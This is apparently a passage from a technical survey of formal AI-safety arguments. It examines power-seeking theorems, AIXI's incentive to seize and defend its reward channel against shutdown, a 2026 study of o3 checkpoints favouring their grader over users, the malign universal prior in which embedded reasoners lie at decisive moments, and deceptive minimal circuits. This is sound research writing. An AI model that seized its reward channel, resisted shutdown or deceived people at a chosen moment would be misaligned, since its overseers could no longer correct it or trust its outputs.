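In all these arguments, power is a means to some other goal. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that a universal agent also maximises power for its own sake. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. An agent has 3 bits of empowerment in a workshop where eight courses of action lead to eight different outcomes, and 0 bits in a locked cupboard where every action has the same result.

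Their claim concerns Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through all possible plans. Let ζ be its prediction and π* the optimal policy. The divergence D_KL(π*‖ζ) measures how far apart they are, and it is zero when they assign the same probabilities. Hayashi and Takahashi derive an equation for "variational" empowerment over k steps, which in slightly simplified notation is

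$$\mathcal{E}\;=\;\mathcal{I}\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*}_{i}\,\|\,\zeta_{i})\Big],$$

where 𝓘 is the ordinary empowerment. As the agent learns, they argue, the divergence goes to zero, so variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Variational empowerment is a lower bound on empowerment, and the divergence is the gap between them. Closing the gap makes the bound exact but doesn't give the agent more control. Suppose the agent's reward is 1 in the cupboard and 0 in the workshop. The optimal policy is to enter the cupboard and stay there. As the agent learns this policy, the divergence falls to zero, and the agent's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0.

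The step before that is also doubtful. The convergence result that Hayashi and Takahashi rely on concerns the value of the agent's policy, not the policy itself. If two levers give the same reward, always pulling the left one does as well as an optimal policy of always pulling the right one, although the divergence between the two policies is infinite. The original Self-AIXI also doesn't contain the divergence term, which Hayashi and Takahashi add with an adjustable weight.

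They also describe an agent choosing between a region with many possible actions and one with few, where the short-term rewards are equal. They expect a pure reward maximiser to be indifferent and an empowerment-seeking agent to prefer the region with more control. But AIXI also counts later rewards, so it would prefer that region too if it expected to earn more there eventually. This is the familiar case of seeking power as a means to reward.

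### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that to support fears of catastrophe, a theorem would have to show that many intelligent agents would likely pursue something so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power would help with many goals isn't enough. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He raises three objections to using the theorem of Turner and colleagues to support these fears.

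The theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. It might explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.

Thorstad also proposes a trick in which designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the robot above can otherwise choose among three rooms, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 10 of its 13 possible positions. By the counting argument, most such agents would go there and stay, so the danger would be easy to avoid. If a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as equivalent, then counting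 states doesn't predict its behavior, and the same doubt applies to the original argument about shutdown.

His third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would greatly increase the number of bad arrangements without making him any more likely to have one of them. To turn a count of arrangements into a probability, we would need to know which values training tends to produce.

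This third objection seems right, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They note that some arrangements are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem therefore gives a reason not to assume that an arbitrary goal is safe, but it doesn't estimate how often trained agents will be dangerous.

Thorstad is more optimistic about what training produces. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to infect everyone with tumors to speed up research. This is weak evidence, since a system's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it would do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis (Turner, 2022), counters this kind of optimism by arguing that an AI may know what we want and still not do it. AIXI is an extreme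 case. It could predict its teacher's disapproval perfectly, but the disapproval would affect its choice only by changing its reward.

None of the three objections removes AIXI's incentive to control its reward channel. A delusion box is a kind of Dreamland, since the agent could receive the maximum reward there without harming anyone. But the agent would still have a reason to guard the box against people who might switch it off.

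### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest claim. His agent maximises expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events, where each path ends in one of several outcomes. The agent has more power at a position in the tree if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over the outcomes from there. Its utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance, no utility function ruled out, and a negligible chance that it values every outcome equally.

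If one position offers every option another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set of options can improve on the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the position that offers it. Survival is an approximate example of greater power, because an agent that stays on can either do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it were off, or do something else. Free information is another example, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. These results don't require rewards at every step, and unlike the earlier theorem, they imply that an agent may accept some loss or risk to gain power.

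Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position random agents will prefer. His proof compares the ability to prevent one outcome with the ability to make one outcome more likely. For example, with four outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out one outcome and leave the others equally likely, while another lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

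| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers a veto, and one that is hard to please prefers a boost. We can't say which position is more attractive without knowing which kind of agent we have.

This limit matters less for an agent with a chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome is valuable under almost every utility function. Suppose such power would be worth 0.99 to an agent, and a failed attempt to gain it would be worth 0. If the agent's present prospects are worth 0.6, it should try as long as the risk of failure is below about 39 percent. If they are worth 0.95, it should try only if the risk is below about 4 percent. The theory is therefore most predictive for an agent that can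 plausibly overpower everyone else and has poor prospects otherwise, and much less predictive for one among many agents of similar strength.

One agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney also leaves open how likely real AI systems are to have anything like random goals, so his results support only one premise of the argument for catastrophe.

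### What a fixed budget leaves out

A capable agent has an obvious reason to seek more computing power, but AIXItl can't directly represent that reason. Its limits t and l are part of its definition, not of the world it models. No action can raise t from 1,000 steps per cycle to 2,000, so no program it considers can assign a higher reward to doing so. AIXItl could still rent a data centre, send it a question and read the answer in a later cycle, but it would model the data centre as just another object that returns useful observations. It would have the same difficulty representing a power cut that stopped its own computer.

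AIXItl's definition doesn't predict whether a bounded agent would try to expand its budget, but that isn't evidence that it wouldn't. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, whose axioms describe its own hardware, can have a reason to build a faster computer.

The same separation between agent and world causes other problems for AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) states several commonly alleged failures precisely and proves that they occur. It focuses on a variant of AIXI that seems a natural way to make the agent part of the world, because it predicts its own actions along with its observations, as if one program produced both.

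However, like AIXI, this variant can stay wrong about actions it never takes, including ones that affect its own hardware. Suppose a robot has never cut its own power cable. A short program may correctly predict that the robot will leave the cable alone, but also imply that cutting it would be harmless. If a reward later seemed to lie behind the cable, the robot might cut it. Such an agent could fail to protect its hardware, so we can't infer from AIXI's incentive to secure its reward how well a physical version would secure it.

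### Do trained systems seek reward?

AIXI maximises reward by definition, but a trained neural network may not. In the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner argued that reward is better understood as a signal that changes the network during training. A network rewarded for fetching coffee may learn to fetch it without representing the reward. The argument about the reward channel wouldn't apply directly to such a network.

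A trained system might seek power even if it doesn't seek reward. In one scenario in Turner's thesis, agents learn goals that went along with reward during training, such as staying alive and gaining resources, and take power from people to pursue them. Turner doubts that trained systems seek reward, but at the time he still put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 percent, although he says he doesn't make the full case for that figure.

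*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) examined this question using versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's more often.

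This is evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model toward seeking high scores from whatever grades it, and it counts against the view that trained models never learn to represent reward. But all the versions came from one run, and safety training might change the result. Giving a grader answers it scores highly is much less extreme than taking control of the grader. To take control, a model would also need goals that extend beyond the current task and a realistic opportunity to interfere.

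## Programs inside the search that have aims of their own

Levin search is designed only to find a program that passes its checker, and a predictor only to get the next symbol right. But a search over all programs also runs some that are themselves agents, since planning is a kind of computation. Most of them get too little time or weight to matter. How much harm the others could do depends on how the search evaluates them.

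### Checking every answer

Suppose Levin search is looking for a prime factor of a large number, and one of its programs contains a planner that aims to get more computing time. The schedule fixes the program's share in advance, and the search rejects any output that isn't a prime factor. If the number is the product of two primes, the planner can only choose which of them to print. If its aims take 50 bits to encode, the program also gets 2^50 times less computing time than the same factoring method without them.

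This protection works only if the checker tests everything that matters. If a million bridge designs pass, a planner could pick one with a weakness that the checker doesn't look for. The protection also requires that the program have no effect except through its output. On a real computer, a planner might find a flaw in the software that isolates it from other programs, and the checker would not detect this.

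### Judging by past data

A predictor has to evaluate programs by their past predictions because nobody can check a forecast in advance. In Solomonoff induction, programs that fit the data so far keep their universal prior weights, 2^(-l(p)).

Two programs that have made the same forecasts so far keep the same relative weight, however long the record is. Suppose a 300-bit program always forecasts correctly, while a 290-bit program forecasts correctly until the next election and then gives a false forecast. Until the election, the shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one.

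The standard guarantee does not prevent this, because it limits how many mistakes a predictor makes but not when it makes them. Suppose a predictor always follows the majority of the weight. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the true program has K bits, its weight of 2^(-K) always remains, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes. As a commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) points out, a program with goals could save its false forecast for the moment when it would be most useful. It could also give false forecasts about actions that the user is unlikely to take, which later data would rarely expose.

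Wyeth writes in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that a harmful program with too much prior weight could leave AIXI with a lasting false belief about how its rewards arise. AIXI would still maximise expected reward, but it might look like an agent that had learned the wrong goal.

### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that programs with aims of their own might control a large part of the universal prior. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which holds AIXI to one policy, requires a badly chosen machine, whereas Christiano's argument concerns ordinary ones. Mark Xu's exposition, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), goes roughly as follows:

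1. Some very short programs simulate whole worlds. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Depending on the programming language, the rules take between 6 and 96 bytes. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life, and 2 bytes for a rule that reads the program's output from one cell. His total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.
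2. If such a world runs for long enough, life may evolve there and some of it may learn to reason.
3. The reasoners could discover that their physics is simple, and conclude that a program simulating their world has substantial weight in the universal prior. They could work out which places a short program would probably read its output from, and take control of those places.
4. Some of them might want to influence other worlds. They would look for worlds where somebody uses the universal prior to make an important decision, and output the data that this user is going to observe. Their program would then predict the user's data correctly and keep its weight.
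5. At the decisive moment, they would output a false continuation that leads the user to do what they want.

The fifth step needs no extra code, because the reasoners themselves choose the day on which to lie. An explicit instruction to lie on a certain day would make the program longer.

### How much weight the reasoners could have

The intended explanation of a camera's data is a program that simulates our universe and specifies where the camera is. Suppose this takes K bits. The reasoners' program also has to single out our data. At best, they could reproduce the universal prior but leave out every string that doesn't bear on an important decision. Let c be the cost in bits of specifying their world and its output rule. If the strings they keep have a total weight of 2^(-g), leaving out the rest multiplies the weight of each of these by 2^g. Their program then gives our data a weight of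 2^(-(K+c-g)), so

$$\frac{\text{weight through the reasoners}}{\text{weight of the intended explanation}}=2^{\,g-c}.$$

The reasoners dominate if g is larger than c. Xu guesses that they would care about only one world in a million to a billion, because the others use a universal machine on which the reasoners' world is complicated. He also guesses that one decision in 1,000 is important. Together these guesses put g at 30 to 40 bits. His lowest estimate for c is 80 bits, so on these figures the reasoners would have at most about a trillionth of the weight of the intended explanation.

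However, g should also include the saving from ignoring places where nobody is making a decision. Wyeth notes that, under the universal prior, observations might just as well come from inside a star. Suppose a program could read data from 2^200 places and times, of which only 2^80 feed into any decision. That would add 120 bits to g, making it as high as 160. With c at 128, the reasoners would have about four billion times the weight of the intended explanation. The conclusion therefore depends on quantities that nobody can estimate to within 100 bits.

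Xu also compares the 16 bytes with the data a user would already have before an important decision, which he puts at a million bytes or more. This comparison understates the length penalty on the reasoners' world, because both programs have to account for the same million bytes and only the difference between their lengths matters.

### Doubtful steps

The reasoners cannot observe their program's output, so they have to guess where it comes from. They can send the same message through many likely channels at once. If one guess in 1,000 is right, guessing puts them at a 10-bit disadvantage. A related problem is that the simplest rules read from the beginning of the simulation, long before any life exists. Xu reports Christiano's answer that the intended program also has to specify a starting time, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions.

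It is also unclear why the reasoners would try to influence decisions in other worlds. Simulating those worlds would take resources they could use for themselves, and civilisations with opposite aims might cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that one very simple world may have most of the influence over any given decision. Even 100 equally influential civilisations could agree that each will act with a probability of 1 percent.

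Wyeth lists six conditions that the reasoners' world must meet. It has to be simple, produce intelligent life, do so fairly quickly, contain enough computing power, have inhabitants who care a great deal about influencing other worlds, and perhaps allow them to coordinate with similar civilisations. If each condition independently had a one in ten chance of being met, requiring all six would add a penalty of only about 20 bits. Doubts of this kind therefore weaken the argument less than one might expect, though a condition that was impossible to meet would weaken it much more.

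The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024) that reasoners inside the programs could influence the ideal universal prior, but not the methods people would actually use. No program can compute the universal prior, so the reasoners can only simulate people who use a practical substitute. Anyone designing a substitute would favor programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a world whose inhabitants simulate ours is extremely slow.

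A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert on a panel of ten doesn't need to build a copy of a government to guess how it will decide whom to trust. The commenter agreed that a predictor making the best possible use of its computing time should be safe, because no program inside it could predict better, but pointed out that people rarely build algorithms that efficient. nostalgebraist answered that an idealised theory can be badly wrong even about cases very close to the ideal. For example, a theory of flight that ignores the thin layer of air next to the wing gets the forces wrong.

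*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives another reason not to assume that results about the ideal predictor carry over to real ones. Universal priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, but their computable approximations don't always converge. A real predictor might therefore keep depending on its designers' choice of machine, and that choice also affects how much weight the reasoners get.

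### Restatements since 2024

*Malign Prior Arguments*, an index that Abram Demski updated in February 2026, lists ten blog posts on the subject. Nobody in the debate has turned Christiano's argument into a theorem, and two of the recent posts try to identify what it depends on.

David Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior. He imagines an honest oracle whose only task is to predict what people will observe. During a dispute with aliens, people ask it whether their president will later approve of going to war or of giving in. The oracle reasons that simulations of such a moment take few resources to run, so it is probably in one. It expects the simulators to favor the aliens, and to show it an approving president only if people give in. It therefore predicts that the president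 will approve of giving in, although war would have worked out better in the real world.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is asking for probabilities without considering how much each case matters. Suppose the oracle is 99.9 percent sure that it is in a short simulation, but the decision matters a million times more if the world is real. Weighted by probability, the real world then accounts for 99.9 percent of the stakes, and a decision-maker should act almost as if the simulation didn't exist. This is a good reason not to base decisions on such an oracle's probabilities alone. Matolcsi says that probably none of this matters in practice, at least in the intermediate term.

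Wyeth used to think that Christiano's argument didn't describe an attack, since if correct reasoning implies that we are probably in a simulation, we should believe it too. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't account for having to run on a computer inside the world it predicts. It assigns too low a probability to its data coming from a decision-maker's sensor, although any predictor would receive its data that way. This error gives extra weight to worlds where somebody takes a special interest in decision-makers.

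Wyeth still guesses that the prior probably isn't harmful in practice. One reason is that a program predicting an intervention at a particular moment must specify that moment, and few moments have short descriptions. Out of a billion moments, at most about 2.1 million can have a description of 20 bits or fewer. The expected rate of interventions therefore falls as time passes without one. But it falls slowly, and he accepts that the problem could affect a predictor for many years, particularly around important decisions.

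### Charging for time

The universal prior ignores running time, so a program can simulate an entire world at no cost. Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, gives less weight to strings that take a long time to compute. It uses the phases of Levin search, with a budget of 2^i steps in phase i, and the weight of a string x is

$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\to_i x}2^{-l(p)},$$

where p →ᵢ x means that p's output in phase i begins with x. A program that needs t steps to print x first manages this in about phase l(p) + log₂ t. Its total contribution is therefore between one and two times 2^(-2l(p))/t. Length counts twice, because a longer program gets both less time and less weight.

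In 2016, Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied a variant in which each program contributes 2^(-l(p))/t, the same trade-off as in Levin complexity. They proved that this variant learns to predict any random sequence whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. Its guarantee is weaker than Solomonoff induction's because the true program's weight shrinks as its running time grows. If a 100-bit program prints n symbols in n² steps, the variant's total loss over a million symbols is at most about 140 bits, compared with 100 for Solomonoff induction.

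Filan and his co-authors also showed that the variant can be computed in doubly exponential time (steps growing like 2^(2^n) for a string of length n), but not in polynomial time. They proved smaller upper limits on the time needed to compute Schmidhuber's original, though it can't be computed in polynomial time either. The original predicts deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time, but they left open how well it predicts random sequences.

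To see how a charge for time affects the reasoners, suppose their program is shorter than one that predicts our data directly, but much slower:

| | Program with reasoners | Direct predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 200 bits | 280 bits |
| Running time | 2^200 steps | 2^40 steps |
| Weight in the universal prior | 2^(-200) | 2^(-280) |
| Weight in the 2016 variant | 2^(-400) | 2^(-320) |
| Weight in Schmidhuber's speed prior | about 2^(-600) | about 2^(-600) |

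The universal prior gives the reasoners 2^80 times as much weight as the direct predictor, and the 2016 variant does the reverse. In Schmidhuber's version the two have about equal weight, because counting length twice helps the shorter program. Penalizing running time therefore helps, but not always enough. Doubling a program's running time only halves its weight, so in the 2016 variant a world that takes 2^200 steps to simulate is penalized no more than 200 extra bits of code would be.

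A strict time limit would exclude such worlds. But another commenter on Wyeth's post points out that it would usually exclude an exact simulation of our own universe too. The predictor would then rely on faster approximations, and one of these might be a general learning algorithm better than the predictor. That algorithm could be harmless, but it could also have goals. It wouldn't need to simulate billions of years of evolution, so a penalty on running time would hardly affect it.

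### Can the smallest program for a task be deceptive?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization for cases where a learned model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimizer. The paper calls such a model deceptively aligned if the model behaves well during training only so that the training process will select it.

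The simplest program for a hard task may well have aims of its own, because a powerful search for a very simple goal can have a short description. Christiano conjectured in 2018 that the fastest program would not have them. A deceptive program has to work out whether training is over, a step that a program that just does the task can skip. Researchers make the question precise by asking about the smallest circuit that does the task, meaning the loop-free network with the fewest logic gates. The smallest circuit is not quite the same as the fastest program, but unnecessary computation counts against a candidate in both cases.

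Evan Hubinger argued against the conjecture in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). His proof rests on two assumptions:

- For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well enough first searches for a good policy and then runs it.
- On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

Hubinger then combines the tasks into one. Each episode takes place entirely within one of the original tasks, picked at random. A circuit does well enough on the combined task exactly when it does well enough on the original set, so the smallest circuit is the same for both. This circuit is therefore deceptive in at least one part of the combined task.

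The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task also has a deceptive smallest circuit, but it doesn't show that any smallest circuit is deceptive. The result depends mostly on its assumptions. One commenter noted that the proof never uses the fact that the circuit searches, and that any other property could replace deception.

Hubinger defends the first assumption with tasks such as classifying an image from labelled examples. People solve these with machine learning, and the smallest circuit might do so too. Critics objected that a circuit could store the right policy for each task instead of searching for it. Storing policies probably does give a smaller circuit when there are few tasks. But if each stored policy takes 1,000 gates and a general learning method takes a million, the learning method is smaller once there are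 more than 1,000 tasks. The critics' better objection is that a circuit built from good shortcuts might be smaller than either, and nobody has shown otherwise for any realistic set of tasks.

The second assumption is plausible because the size limit applies to the whole circuit and doesn't require its inner search to favor small or fast policies. Looking for simple policies may well be a quick way to search, which would bring back the original problem. Hubinger describes this as a failure to forward the guarantee, and compares it with the difficulty tiling agents have trusting their successors. If designers could make the inner search follow the same rule as the outer one, the counterexample might fail. If both assumptions hold, his result shows that penalizing computation cannot be a complete solution, but it could still be part of one.

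Hubinger also warns that the argument for the simplest program doesn't carry over directly to real machine learning, which doesn't pick the shortest program that fits its data. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth doubts that a capable system would suddenly pursue a different goal because, for example, the year had changed. Training has rewarded the system across a wide range of tasks and through several changes of setting, and a change of date that disrupted its goals might also disrupt its abilities. This doubt is reasonable for a network that has only learned habits tied to certain dates, but it is less reassuring for one that contains a planner, because a planner can keep all its skills and use them for a different goal.
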